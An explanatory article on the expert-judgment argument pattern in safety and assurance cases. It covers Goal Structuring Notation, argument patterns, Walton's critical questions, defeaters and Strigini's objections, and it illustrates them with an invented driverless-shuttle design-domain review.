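# The expert-judgment argument pattern in assurance cases

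## Assurance cases and properties that cannot be tested directly

An assurance case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, it is called a safety case. Other cases concern security or reliability, and the ICO's *Annexe 5*, a guidance page from Britain's data-protection regulator, deals with cases about the fairness of an AI system. Makers of aircraft, reactors and medical devices write assurance cases to convince a regulator, and themselves, that a system is fit for service. Much of the evidence comes from tests, but some claims cannot be settled by any test. For those claims, the case relies on the conclusions of qualified people who have studied the matter. The expert-judgment pattern is a reusable argument for why others should rely on those conclusions.

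### Why regulators ask for an argument

Safety law began with specific instructions. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required every seam to have at least two outlets. A rule like that guards well against the accident that prompted it but does little to make a new kind of machine safe.

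Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the move away from such rules. In 1972 a British government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. The idea gained support after an accident at the Flixborough chemical plant killed 28 people in 1974 and an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and within a decade of their adoption reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%, though this figure doesn't separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes the industry made after the disaster. British law now requires safety cases for nuclear energy, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety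 Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) notes, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires them for infusion pumps.

Early safety cases were long narratives in which the reasoning was hard to find. According to Rushby, explicit arguments began in the late 1970s, when British engineers had to assess an American reactor design that used computers for safety functions, including shutdown. They had no good way to fit computers into the old narrative, so they began to require a written argument for why the evidence met the goals.

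That argument is the main thing an assurance case adds to an ordinary standard. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but does not state why meeting them is enough. For familiar technology, the safety record of airliners is evidence that it is. A developer who uses an unfamiliar method has no such record and must supply the reasoning. Machine learning is a current example. FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) concerns a learned component at the highest level of software criticality.

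### A small case in Goal Structuring Notation

Most authors draw the argument as a diagram. The most widely used notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community of safety engineers, now maintains it. The SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements.

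An invented example shows all six. A control unit contains three identical computers, called channels, which calculate the same output. A voter compares the three values and passes on the value that at least two of them produce. The manufacturer wants to claim that the unit keeps working if it loses a channel.

| Element | Shape | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, true or false | "The unit gives correct output when any one channel fails" |
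| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goal splits into sub-goals | "Argument over each identified way a channel can fail" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | "Fault-injection test report" |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that fixes scope or meaning | "List of channel failure modes" |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left without support on purpose | "No two channels fail at the same time" |
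| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for the choice of goal or strategy | "Only a channel's output can affect the voter" |

Suppose the list of failure modes has three entries: a channel goes silent, sends a wrong value, or sends its value late. The strategy then yields a sub-goal for each entry, the claim that the unit still gives correct output despite that failure. Engineers can test all three claims by disconnecting a channel, corrupting its value or delaying it, and then comparing the unit's output with the right answer. The test reports become the solutions at the foot of the diagram.

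Arrows with solid heads run from a goal down to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads attach context, assumptions and justifications. According to SCSC, someone who draws sub-goals G2, G3 and G4 beneath G1 is asserting that the truth of all three is sufficient to establish G1. An assumption on the strategy qualifies the whole step, so here G2, G3 and G4 are asserted to imply G1 provided that no two channels fail at once. The arrows may not form a loop, since a goal would then support itself. A goal must be a full sentence that can be true or false, while a solution is a noun phrase, because a test report is not a claim by itself.

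SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true, but the diagram does make weak points easier to find. In the example, the top goal covers the channels but leaves out the voter, whose failure could stop the unit. The three sub-goals also do not guarantee the top goal. A faulty channel might flood the shared link with messages and block the two healthy channels. If that failure is missing from the list, every test can pass while the top goal is false.

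The main alternative to GSN is Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from the London safety consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that people can assess as true or false. A claim corresponds to a GSN goal, an argument to a strategy, and evidence to a solution. Rushby finds the two notations similar apart from their shapes, the direction of their arrows, and their emphasis. CAE puts more weight on the written justification for each step, and GSN on the overall structure. GSN lets an author join a goal to its sub-goals with no strategy in between. Rushby dislikes this because readers may assume different reasons for the step without noticing that they disagree.

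### Argument patterns

Engineers who have argued that one system is safe tend to reuse the argument for the next. In *Safety Case Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid saw engineers copying and pasting these arguments and thought it dangerous. The new system's context may break an assumption, and if the original argument had a flaw, nobody can trace the copies. They borrowed their remedy from software engineering, where designers were already cataloguing reusable solutions as "design patterns".

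An argument pattern is a reusable argument structure with placeholders, which GSN writes in curly brackets. One of Kelly and McDermid's examples has the top goal "{System X} is Safe". The goal below it, "{Function Y} is safe", is repeated for every safety-related function the system performs. The pattern also requires a claim that either the functions do not interact or their interactions cause no hazard. Filling in the placeholders is called instantiation. In a case for a car's brakes, the author replaces {System X} with the braking system and {Function Y} with normal braking, emergency braking and so on. A small triangle marks an element whose placeholder is still open, and a hollow diamond marks a goal that still lacks support.

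SCSC expects a pattern to include a diagram and a written description of its intent, the circumstances in which it applies, and the work that remains after someone has used it. The list of remaining work can be long. Kelly and McDermid's fully documented pattern is for arguing that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle of British safety regulation. After filling in every placeholder, an author must still support goals for each tolerable hazard, including the claim that reducing the risk further would require disproportionate expense, and someone has to decide what is disproportionate.

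Assurance case patterns have become a research field of their own. In *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns*, Odu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 92 studies from January 2003 to October 2023 and found new patterns emerging for systems that contain machine learning. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), for example, applied patterns to ACAS-Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*. The online catalogue that SCSC compiles from published work includes patterns for fault-tree evidence, safety margins and software that must not act too late, but none for a claim that rests on an expert's judgment.

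### Claims with no decisive test

The missing failure mode in the voter example illustrates a general difficulty. A test checks a system's behavior under a condition that somebody thought to set up, so passing every test does not show that the set of conditions is complete. This problem becomes pressing when a system works in the open world.

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developers intend a system to operate. For a driverless shuttle, it might specify road types, speed range, weather, lighting and other road users.

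Much of the rest of a safety case depends on the ODD, because developers choose training data, test scenarios and hazards to cover it. A single counterexample can refute the goal "The ODD includes every operating condition that affects safety", for example if low winter sun on wet asphalt blinds the camera and the ODD never mentions glare. Trial operation can't prove the goal, but it can help estimate how common missing conditions could be. If a condition missing from the ODD turns up on a proportion *p* of trips, and trips are independent, the chance of meeting none in *n* trips is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. So after 10,000 trips without meeting a missing condition, the developer can say with 95% confidence that such conditions occur on fewer than about 3 trips in 10,000. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day could still meet about three a day. The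 calculation also assumes that the trial trips resemble later service and that somebody would recognize a missing condition on seeing one, and people have to judge whether both assumptions hold.

There is also no reference list to compare an operational design domain (ODD) with. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes a method for specifying the ODD of a machine-learning component. In a trial on an airborne collision-avoidance system, the method produced a more detailed ODD than others written for the same use. Comparing the documents alone cannot show whether the coarser ODDs left out something important or the extra detail makes no difference to safety. *SACE*, the University of York's guidance on safety cases for autonomous systems, therefore requires developers to validate their model of the operating domain as well as define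 it.

Requirements raise a similar problem, because testing software against a requirement does not show whether the requirement itself is right. Engineers can test whether software warns the pilot when another aircraft comes within 30 seconds of collision, but those tests cannot show whether 30 seconds is the right figure, or whether a pilot who is already handling another emergency should get the warning at all. Rushby observed in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software in DO-178C's sense, but had traced some to faulty requirements that the software carried out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) accordingly provides separate argument templates for the validity of requirements and for their completeness.

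Explanations are hard to test because the property claimed for them, usefulness, is only partly measurable. Suppose a diagnostic program highlights the part of a scan that most influenced its result, and the developer claims that this explanation is useful to clinicians. The developer can measure how quickly the highlight appears and whether hiding that region changes the result. A trial can also compare the decisions of doctors who see the highlight with those of doctors who do not. This is good evidence, and a developer who can afford the trial should run it. But the claim also covers situations outside the trial, such as a rare disease that no patient in it had, or a tired doctor who mistakes the highlight for a diagnosis. Someone who knows clinical work has to judge whether the trial's result will hold on the ward. Expert judgment is also needed when the claim is that an explanation is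 useful to a pilot who has seconds to read why an autopilot is about to turn.

### Three roles for experts

Experts enter an assurance case in different capacities, and the voter example has room for all of them.

One use of expert judgment is to supply a missing number. A manufacturer may need a channel's failure rate but have too few hours of operation to measure it, so an experienced engineer estimates the rate for use in a calculation. Other estimates concern the argument itself. *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning* (Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to elicit how uncertain people are about the parts of a case. A failure rate at least has a true value, and enough operating data will show how good the estimate was.

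Experts also review whole cases, judging from outside the argument whether all of it together justifies putting the control unit into service. ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) is written for independent assessors who do this, and NCC Group (2024) offers model wording for their conclusion. The reviewer first cites the case and other relevant documentation as the basis, then states a verdict beginning "I judge the proposed system to be" (for example, adequately safe or unsafe), and then gives reasons for trusting that judgment. A known weakness is that reviewers may not agree. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) names the lack of objective acceptance criteria as a main obstacle to certification by assurance case, since different auditors ought to reach the same result. *LLMs as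 Judges* (2025) explores handing part of the review to language models.

The remaining role is to judge whether a property holds, and this is the role the expert-judgment pattern serves. The expert's conclusion supports one particular goal in the argument, such as that the list of failure modes is complete, the requirement is valid, or the explanation is useful. The expert answers yes or no and gives reasons, and often no later measurement will confirm a yes.

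GSN allows an author to support such a goal with a single circle that reads "Minutes of expert review". Rushby's reconstruction of part of DO-178C as an assurance case similarly lists "Human review and tracing" as the evidence for the claim that the software requirements comply with the system requirements, with a separate field for describing the procedures and how reliable they are. A regulator can learn from the circle alone that a review took place, but not who took part, what material they had or exactly what they concluded. The expert-judgment pattern makes each of these three matters a goal that needs its own evidence.

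## How the argument is structured and why it might hold

The pattern begins with a goal of the form "{item} satisfies {property}". The item can be any product of the engineering work, such as a requirement, a training dataset, a list of hazards or an operational design domain (ODD). The strategy, "argue by expert judgment", sits beneath this goal, and the goals of team adequacy, input sufficiency and verdict sit beneath the strategy. In the layout below, each element belongs to the nearest less-indented line above it.

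```
Goal: {Item} satisfies {property}
    Context: {definition of the property}
    Context: {acceptance criterion}
    Context: {version of the item}
    Strategy: Argue by expert judgment
        Justification: {why a verdict reached in this way is likely to be right}
        Goal (team adequacy): {Team} has the competence, breadth and
                independence needed to judge whether {item} satisfies {property}
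            Solution: {evidence about the members}
        Goal (input sufficiency): {Team} received the correct and complete
                information needed to judge whether {item} satisfies {property}
            Solution: {evidence about the inputs}
        Goal (verdict): {Team} concluded that {item} satisfies {property}
            Solution: {signed record with reasons, conditions and dissent}
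```

A hypothetical company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. The item is version 4 of its ODD, and the property is completeness. The team is a camera specialist, a brake engineer and a bus driver who has worked the same streets for ten winters. They receive the ODD, a survey of the route, the local weather records and the incident log of the bus service that the shuttle will replace.

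The context elements define what the team is judging. Completeness here means that the ODD lists every condition on the route that changes how far the cameras can see or how quickly the shuttle can stop. Without this definition, a reader might think "complete" means that every heading in the company's template has an entry. No ODD covers everything, so the company's acceptance criterion allows the team to ignore conditions that the company expects less than once in ten years. Without that criterion, two members who agreed about everything in the document might vote differently because only one of them took earthquakes into account. The version matters because engineers keep editing documents after a review. If the company adds a night service in version 5, the verdict on version 4 does not apply to it.

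Such definitions are easy to leave out. In *Assurance Case Patterns On-line Catalogue*, Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz (2017) reworked an existing assurance case of about 750 elements for a patient-controlled pain relief pump. To apply one of the patterns, they had to define the pump's intended use and intended environment, which the original case had not stated explicitly.

The verdict goal is a claim about what the team concluded, which anyone can check against the signed record. If the author instead writes "Version 4 of the ODD is complete", the sub-goal repeats the top goal and the argument is circular. Team adequacy and input sufficiency then add no support, because the author has already assumed what the team was supposed to establish.

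### Where the pattern comes from

This layout is reconstructed from several publications. The form of the top goal comes from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry. *Justifying trust in AI/ML system using Engineering Models and Assurance Cases* (Adeljouma, Chenevier and colleagues, 2022) models each engineering activity with its inputs and outputs. It attaches expected properties to these items and turns each pairing of item and property into a goal, such as "The ML system is robust", where the system and the property are placeholders. A goal can have several alternative strategies for the engineer to choose from, each with its own tree of sub-goals and its own limitations. *Assurance Cases to face the complexity of ML-based systems verification* (Mussot, Jenn and colleagues, 2024) develops the approach further, with tools that automatically produce verification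 plans from the arguments. Gabreau and colleagues arranged their patterns for ACAS-Xu around the objectives of an aviation standard that was still in draft.

The wider literature treats expert judgment as one of several strategies for supporting a claim. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) lists consulting subject matter experts alongside laboratory tests and computer simulation. The pattern catalogues add little. Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz examined 31 publications closely and kept 45 patterns, none of them named for expert judgment. However, they rejected patterns specific to a single industry and ideas without an explicit argument structure, so an expert-judgment pattern could have been in use without reaching their list.

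The two closest parallels to the split into team, inputs and verdict come from outside the catalogues. The philosopher Douglas Walton analysed arguments from expert opinion and set out the later form of his analysis in *On a razor's edge* (2014). The dependability researcher Strigini asked what would justify trusting an expert's judgment in a safety case in a short position paper, *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases* (2004).

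### What fails when a goal is missing

Suppose the shuttle company replaces its team with three software engineers and offers no support for team adequacy. The engineers receive everything they need, study it for a week and sign their names to a yes. None of them has worked with cameras, and none knows that for a fortnight each January the sun sits low at the end of Station Road just as the first shuttle leaves. The ODD omits glare, and the engineers do not notice. Their yes is sincere, but they would have given the same answer whether or not the document covered glare, so the regulator learns almost nothing about glare from it.

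A fourth software engineer would not help, so adequacy includes breadth as well as competence. Independence matters too, because a camera specialist whose bonus depends on the launch date may notice the glare and keep quiet. People who choose advisers do not always want independence, though. *On a razor's edge* describes a study of how Australian civil servants, ministers and ministerial advisers picked researchers to consult. They looked for competence, integrity and benevolence, defined in the study as commitment to the policy reform agenda. In a safety case, the team-adequacy goal would be harder to support if the company had chosen the team for its commitment to launching the shuttle.

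A good team can fail just as badly if its information is poor. The weather records might cover only April to September, or the route survey might predate the tram tracks that the city has since laid across a junction. Missing information is harder to notice than wrong information, which an expert may see is odd. An experienced driver may well ask for the winter records, and the team's competence then makes up for a defect in its inputs. The two goals overlap to that extent, but a company that relies on the overlap is relying on the team to catch the company's own mistakes.

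Qualified people and a full set of documents don't show that the ODD is complete unless the team also reached that verdict. A missing verdict can go unnoticed because the minutes may record only that the team "reviewed" the ODD, or that it found the document clear and well organised, which is a conclusion about a different property. The team may also have decided that the ODD is complete provided the shuttle never runs in snow. If the assurance case omits that condition, the verdict goal is false as written, however good the team and its documents were.

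### Why true sub-goals do not guarantee the top goal

A step in an argument is deductive if true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and inductive if they only make the conclusion more likely. The expert-judgment step is inductive. Even if the company has the right team, gives it the right papers and receives an honest yes, the ODD could still omit a condition that no member has met and no record mentions, such as evening sun reflecting off a glass wing that the hospital has just built.

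An author could make the step deductive by adding the premise "Whenever an adequate team with sufficient inputs concludes that an item has a property, the item has it." But a single mistake by such a team would refute this premise. Weakening "whenever" to "usually" makes the premise believable but the step inductive again. The author could also make the step deductive by defining an adequate team as one that gets the answer right, but then nobody could show that the team was adequate without first finding out whether the ODD was complete, which is the question the team was meant to answer.

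Because the gap remains, the case's author has to give a reason for drawing the conclusion despite it. *Modular Assurance* bases its account on the international standard ISO/IEC 15026. Confidence in a conclusion depends partly on confidence in the premises and partly on the validity of the inference, which the case's author expresses as a justification.

The justification should give a reason to believe that verdicts of this sort tend to be correct. For example, teams with this mix of skills, judging ODDs for slow vehicles on fixed routes, may have seldom missed a condition that later came to light in service. The justification should also give some reason to expect that the team would have said no if the claim were false. "The members are highly qualified" is a poor justification because it only repeats the team-adequacy goal. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous assurance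 cases, also argues that the weight of evidence should depend on how much more probable it makes the claim than the claim's negation. Its example is a passed software test, which has zero weight on one measure if nothing is known about the quality of the requirements or about the oracle (the means of deciding whether an output is correct). A yes from a team that has never been known to say no is similarly weak evidence.

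The justification also has to cover how the team reached its verdict, since the three goals leave that out. Good people with good documents can still say yes because the chairman gave his opinion first, because the deadline is that afternoon, or because they were asked, "Can you confirm that the ODD is complete?" Strigini notes research showing that the way a task is set affects the accuracy of the answers. For instance, people judge probabilities much better when they can count events than when they have to reason in the abstract language of probability. The shuttle team would probably do better if each member wrote down possible missing conditions before anyone spoke.

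### Walton's six questions

Walton thought that many appeals to authority, which logic textbooks had long treated as a fallacy, were reasonable so long as they stayed open to challenge. *Appeal to Expert Opinion* analyses them as a distinct form of argument with its own critical questions. Walton's original version of the argument, from 1989, has three premises: a person, E, has expertise in some domain; E presents a statement, A, as known to be true; and A belongs to that domain. The conclusion is that one may plausibly take A to be true.

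The word "plausibly" marks the argument as defeasible, meaning it stands for now but new information can overturn it. The critical questions test it. If someone asks one and gets no adequate answer, the conclusion loses its support. Otherwise, it stands until someone asks another. The table sets the six questions of the later version beside the expert-judgment pattern.

| Walton's question | In the shuttle example | Goal in the pattern |
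|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is E as an expert? | How much has the camera specialist done, and how well? | Team adequacy |
| Field: is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? | Did that work concern cameras on vehicles, or cameras in factories? | Team adequacy |
| Opinion: what did E assert that implies A? | Did the team conclude "complete", or only "well organised"? | Verdict |
| Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable? | Does any member gain from a yes? | Team adequacy |
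| Consistency: does A agree with what other experts assert? | Has another team found a gap in the same ODD? | No single goal |
| Backup evidence: does E's assertion rest on evidence? | Did the team have the winter records, and did it use them? | Input sufficiency, and the reasons in the verdict |

The pattern fits Walton's questions well on the whole, but it is stricter in one place. An expert who worked from summer weather records has based an opinion on evidence, which satisfies Walton's backup question, but input sufficiency fails because the evidence was incomplete. Two questions from the 1989 list, which Walton later reworded, also suit assurance cases well. One was whether people have interpreted the expert's pronouncement correctly. Misinterpretation is a real risk when the person who writes the case did not sit on the team. The other was whether the opinion agrees with any available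 objective evidence. For the shuttle, that would mean comparing the verdict with the log of its trial runs.

Consistency with other experts is harder to place. Disagreement inside the team belongs in the verdict, as recorded dissent, and an earlier report by another team could go among the inputs. But suppose the company commissioned three teams, heard two say no, and built its case on the one that said yes. The members of the third team are competent and independent, they had every relevant fact about the route, and they concluded that the ODD was complete. A strict reviewer would stretch input sufficiency to include the two earlier reports, but an author could easily read the goal as covering only information about the route. It is safer to add a fourth goal: "The company has disclosed every other expert verdict on this item, and the team has answered those that disagree."

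*On a razor's edge* describes how Carneades, a software system that models arguments, divides the burden of proof between the proponent and the critic. Carneades adds the critical questions to the argument as extra premises. It treats the claim that the expert relied on evidence as an assumption, so a proponent who is asked for the evidence and cannot produce it loses the argument. It treats the claims that the expert is unreliable or that other experts disagree as exceptions, which the critic has to support before they count.

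This division works well enough in ordinary debate, where neither side controls the facts about the expert. In a safety case, however, the developer picks the team, pays it and keeps the files, so a regulator would have trouble proving bias or finding the two teams that said no. The expert-judgment pattern deals with bias by making independence part of a goal, which the developer must support before anyone objects. Disagreement among experts should be handled the same way, which is another reason for the extra goal.

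According to the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, this form of argument is weak even when its premises are true. He cites studies in which experts were only slightly more accurate than chance. *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues that adding premises or critical questions would not repair it, because the scheme would still assume that an expert's judgment is evidence for what the expert judges. The pattern makes that assumption too, and splitting the argument into three goals does not remove it.

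Walton replies that Mizrahi considers only two readings of the rule "if an expert in the field asserts A, then A is true", one that allows no exceptions and one that treats it as a statistical generalisation. Walton instead proposes a rule that people follow by default until somebody gives them a reason not to. This explains how it can be reasonable to accept an expert's word without thinking the expert infallible, but it doesn't settle whether the experts in a given field deserve to be believed by default. If camera specialists did little better than chance at spotting gaps in an ODD, a regulator would be unwise to adopt the rule for them, however well they answered questions about their careers. Mizrahi's challenge therefore has to be met with data from each field. Strigini takes a more encouraging view of the same psychological research than Mizrahi does, pointing out that some experts,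 and some whole categories of experts, have proved routinely good at handling uncertainty.

### Rebutting and undercutting a verdict

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. The American philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think its support fails. In his best-known example, which *On a razor's edge* repeats, an observer concludes that an object is red because it looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The object may still be red, but looking red is no longer a reason to think so, because a white object would also look red under that lamp. Learning about the lamp undercuts the conclusion, whereas seeing that the object is white in daylight would rebut it.

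For the shuttle, an adverse verdict is a rebutting defeater. If a well-chosen team with good papers concludes that the ODD omits glare, the company has a reason to believe that the ODD is incomplete. Discovering that nobody on the team understood cameras, or that the weather records stopped in September, is an undercutting defeater. The ODD may still be complete, but the company has lost its reason for saying so.

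Rebuttals and undercuts call for different repairs. After a rebuttal, the company should either change the ODD and obtain a verdict on the new version, or withdraw the claim. After an undercut, it can keep the ODD and repeat the judgment with the right people or records. A company that responds to a rebuttal by looking for another team is treating it as an undercut, perhaps deliberately.

An undercutting defeater can also apply to an adverse verdict, for example if the team read version 3 by mistake. But an adverse verdict is often easier to check than a favourable one. When a team says that glare is missing from the ODD, anyone can check by reading the document and visiting Station Road on a January morning, so the team's qualifications hardly matter. A favourable verdict gives a reader nothing so specific to check. For the same reason, one dissenter who names a missing condition can outweigh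 any number of colleagues who thought of none, and a record of only the majority's conclusion omits the dissent that a regulator most needs to see.

The same fact can rebut one claim and undercut another. A finding that nobody on the team understood cameras directly rebuts the team-adequacy goal, and so undercuts the claim that the ODD is complete. If the top goal were supported only by a circle marked "Minutes of expert review", that finding would contradict nothing in the diagram. The pattern includes goals that the most likely undercutting defeaters would contradict, so a critic can see which claims to challenge and the developer has to prepare an answer beforehand.

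### Appeals to experience in safety engineering

Walton's method has already reached safety engineering, but the argument from expert opinion served mostly as an illustration. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, quote that scheme with its six questions, then propose ten schemes for arguments about computer systems, each with its own questions. The ten include arguments from hazard avoidance, fault trees, testing and redundancy, but none from expert opinion. Yuan and Kelly mention an argument from developers' experience only as one of many possible further schemes.

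Expert opinion can also help answer the critical questions about other arguments. The argument from hazard avoidance infers that "the system is acceptably safe" from the claim that "all identified hazards are addressed", and its first critical question is how complete the list of hazards is. Yuan and Kelly suggest that engineers can answer by citing their experience and their use of standard techniques. Similarly, the experience of whoever listed the safety-related functions can support the claim that the list is complete, the analysts' experience can support the claim that a formal proof is correct, and the testers' experience can support the claim that they ran the tests properly.

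Yuan and Kelly's example shows how serious the consequences of such an answer can be. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and its computer-controlled brakes did not work for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Because braking in the air is dangerous, a safety feature prevented it until both wheels were on the ground. A crosswind had tilted the plane, so it came down on one wheel. Yuan and Kelly attribute the accident to a hazard that nobody had identified, which led to an error in the specification.

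An appeal to experience addresses only one of the three goals in the expert-judgment pattern. The engineers' experience is a reason to think the team was adequate, but it doesn't show that they had the relevant data, such as data on landings in a crosswind, or that they explicitly concluded that the list of hazards was complete. A reviewer who accepts "experienced engineers drew up the list" as an answer has overlooked these other two goals.

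### Strigini's objection and the infinite regress

Strigini agreed that relying on experts is often necessary, even on hard questions, but objected to how freely safety cases do it. Test results, and the simple calculations that follow from them, tend to be the tidiest part of a case. It is harder for a regulator to decide whether the system is safe enough from different kinds of evidence, such as a sound development process, some months of successful trials and a mathematical proof that covers part of the design. Often no scientific knowledge connects this evidence with the property in question, so somebody invokes expert judgment. Safety cases therefore rely on judgment most heavily for the hard issues, where its accuracy has been least demonstrated.

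Strigini pointed to psychological experiments in which even people trained in probability made serious mistakes when they relied on intuition instead of explicit calculation. He concluded that nobody can trust a particular judgment by a particular expert in advance without an argument for doing so, though not that experts are generally bad at such judgments. He also feared that once a weak opinion enters an organisation, managers may become more confident in an analysis than the specialists who produced it, and people may anchor on a first opinion and revise it too slowly when new experience contradicts it. Keeping the conditions and dissent attached to a verdict offers some protection against this.

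He also objects that an appeal to judgment is a sign that some of the reasoning is missing from the case, and that the experts themselves may not know exactly what is missing. If they could write out all the rules they apply and the grounds for them, the case would rest on those rules, which other experts could examine, and nobody would need to appeal to judgment.

The less a case relies on judgment, the less it depends on trust. As a working rule, then, the shuttle company should move any reasoning the team can spell out from the verdict into the ordinary argument. If the members believe that the ODD covers the weather because they compared it with thirty years of records, that comparison can have its own goal and evidence, and anyone can repeat it. The belief that no other kind of condition matters still rests on judgment, because the team can support it with experience but has no procedure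 for establishing it.

Making reasoning explicit has its own drawbacks. Strigini and his colleagues had experts describe their reasoning as Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how the probability of one statement depends on others. Small networks helped him and others find errors in their own arguments. But people tended to build larger models than they could check or even understand, and results that everyone knew to be untrustworthy still influenced decisions.

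For the judgment that remains, Strigini wanted the case to argue explicitly for trusting the expert. The argument could show that the expert's experience is relevant to the problem and extensive enough for the claim, and that the expert has judged accurately in similar circumstances. In the pattern, relevant experience belongs under team adequacy. The record of accuracy belongs in the justification, because it supplies what the inductive step lacks, a link between earlier verdicts and what actually happened. Strigini remarked that assurance cases did not commonly include such arguments, and he believed the arguments would fail in many important applications.

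A claim of completeness shows why the record is hard to compile, because nothing ever confirms that such a claim is correct. Some mistakes do come to light, though, and a company can count them. Suppose the same team has declared twenty earlier ODDs complete, and vehicles in service have since encountered a missing condition in six of them. The regulator then has a rough idea of how reliable the team's judgment is. Six is a minimum, since some of the other fourteen may have gaps that no vehicle has encountered yet.

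A natural reply to Strigini, and one he makes himself, is that judgment has to come in somewhere, because a case would never end if every statement needed a further argument. He notes that people accept their own checking of a very simple piece of logic without asking for a proof that they checked it correctly, which prevents what he calls an infinite recursion. Others have found judgment at every level of a case. According to *Assurance 2.0*, the step from a piece of evidence to the claim directly above it records a human assessment that the evidence is persuasive. *SCAV'18* (2018), the report of a workshop on autonomous vehicles, describes whole safety cases as typically representing the judgments of expert committees, with uncertainty entering through both the evidence and the reasoning. In Confiance.ai's method, as Obeo's *Modeling Verification & Validation requirements in Capella using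 Assurance Cases* explains it, engineers refine claims until they are easy to prove or "consensually deemed true".

The reply correctly shows that judgment must stop the regress somewhere, but Strigini's examples of good stopping places are all statements that are easy to judge. The reply does not justify stopping at a hard statement because a committee agrees about it. According to Strigini, the purpose of an assurance case is largely to redirect dependence on judgment towards issues on which people can trust it. That is also a fair standard for the expert-judgment pattern, which is worth using if the three goals are easier to judge than the claim they support.

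The verdict goal is easy to check, since a clerk can compare it with the signed record. Team adequacy is fairly easy to check too. A reviewer who knows nothing about cameras can confirm that a specialist spent eight years on vehicle cameras and has no stake in the launch, but would need some knowledge of the subject to decide which specialisms the question requires.

Input sufficiency is harder to establish. The claim that the team had complete information is another completeness claim, and testing cannot settle it, just as testing cannot settle whether the ODD is complete. The company can make the goal more manageable by asking the team to list the information it needs before the review begins. The goal then becomes that the team received the correct version of everything on the list, which is easy to check. But the list still depends on the team's knowledge, so a single gap in that knowledge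 can undermine both the inputs and the verdict. For example, a team that has never thought about glare will not ask for the position of the sun in January or notice that glare is missing from the ODD.

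## What standards and published templates require as evidence

A regulator reading the shuttle company's assurance case did not see how the team judged the operational design domain (ODD) and has to rely on the file. No standard specifies what the file should contain for the expert-judgment pattern as a whole. Functional-safety standards have rules about competence and independence, Adelard's templates list evidence about the people who review a system, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has detailed procedures for consulting experts about earthquakes and buried waste. A company has to put its own requirements together from these.

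According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), every document used as evidence should be relevant to the claim and compiled or approved by people with the competence and authority to do so. It should also be auditable and under configuration control, so that a reader can tell the current version from obsolete ones. An author may leave an assertion without evidence only if practitioners would find it self-evident, and the completeness of an ODD is not self-evident.

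For any piece of evidence, Bloomfield and colleagues separate the claim that it appears to demonstrate something from the claim that it is trustworthy. In the expert-judgment pattern, the signed verdict supports the first claim, and showing that the team was adequate and its inputs were sufficient supports the second.

### Team adequacy

British defence engineers use the abbreviation SQEP for suitably qualified and experienced personnel. The term appears throughout the templates that Adelard wrote for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government agency. The hazard-analysis template has a separate claim that SQEP carried out the analysis. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest supporting this claim with evidence of people's background, expertise, qualifications and training in specific areas. They also want a broad mix of people, including end users, safety experts, and specialists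 in autonomous systems and in the particular type of machine learning that the system uses.

The shuttle company's team lacks some of the expertise on that list. The bus driver knows the streets, but nobody specialises in safety analysis. If a neural network interprets the camera images, the team also needs someone who knows which conditions cause such networks to make errors, since the network may misinterpret an image that looks clear to a camera specialist.

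A CV that lists only job titles is weak evidence. The file should connect each member's work with the question, for example "measured glare on forward-facing cameras for two bus manufacturers, 2017 to 2022". A grid with the topics in the ODD down one side and the members across the top also helps, because an empty row marks a topic that nobody on the team understands.

Bloomfield and colleagues concede that completeness is difficult to claim with absolute assurance. For a set of safety requirements, they therefore ask for evidence of suitably qualified and experienced personnel (SQEP), coverage of hazards that people have already encountered, and a justification that no further requirements are necessary. Anyone can check the coverage of known hazards against accident records. No such records exist for hazards that have not yet caused an accident, so the case for having covered those depends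 much more on who looked for them.

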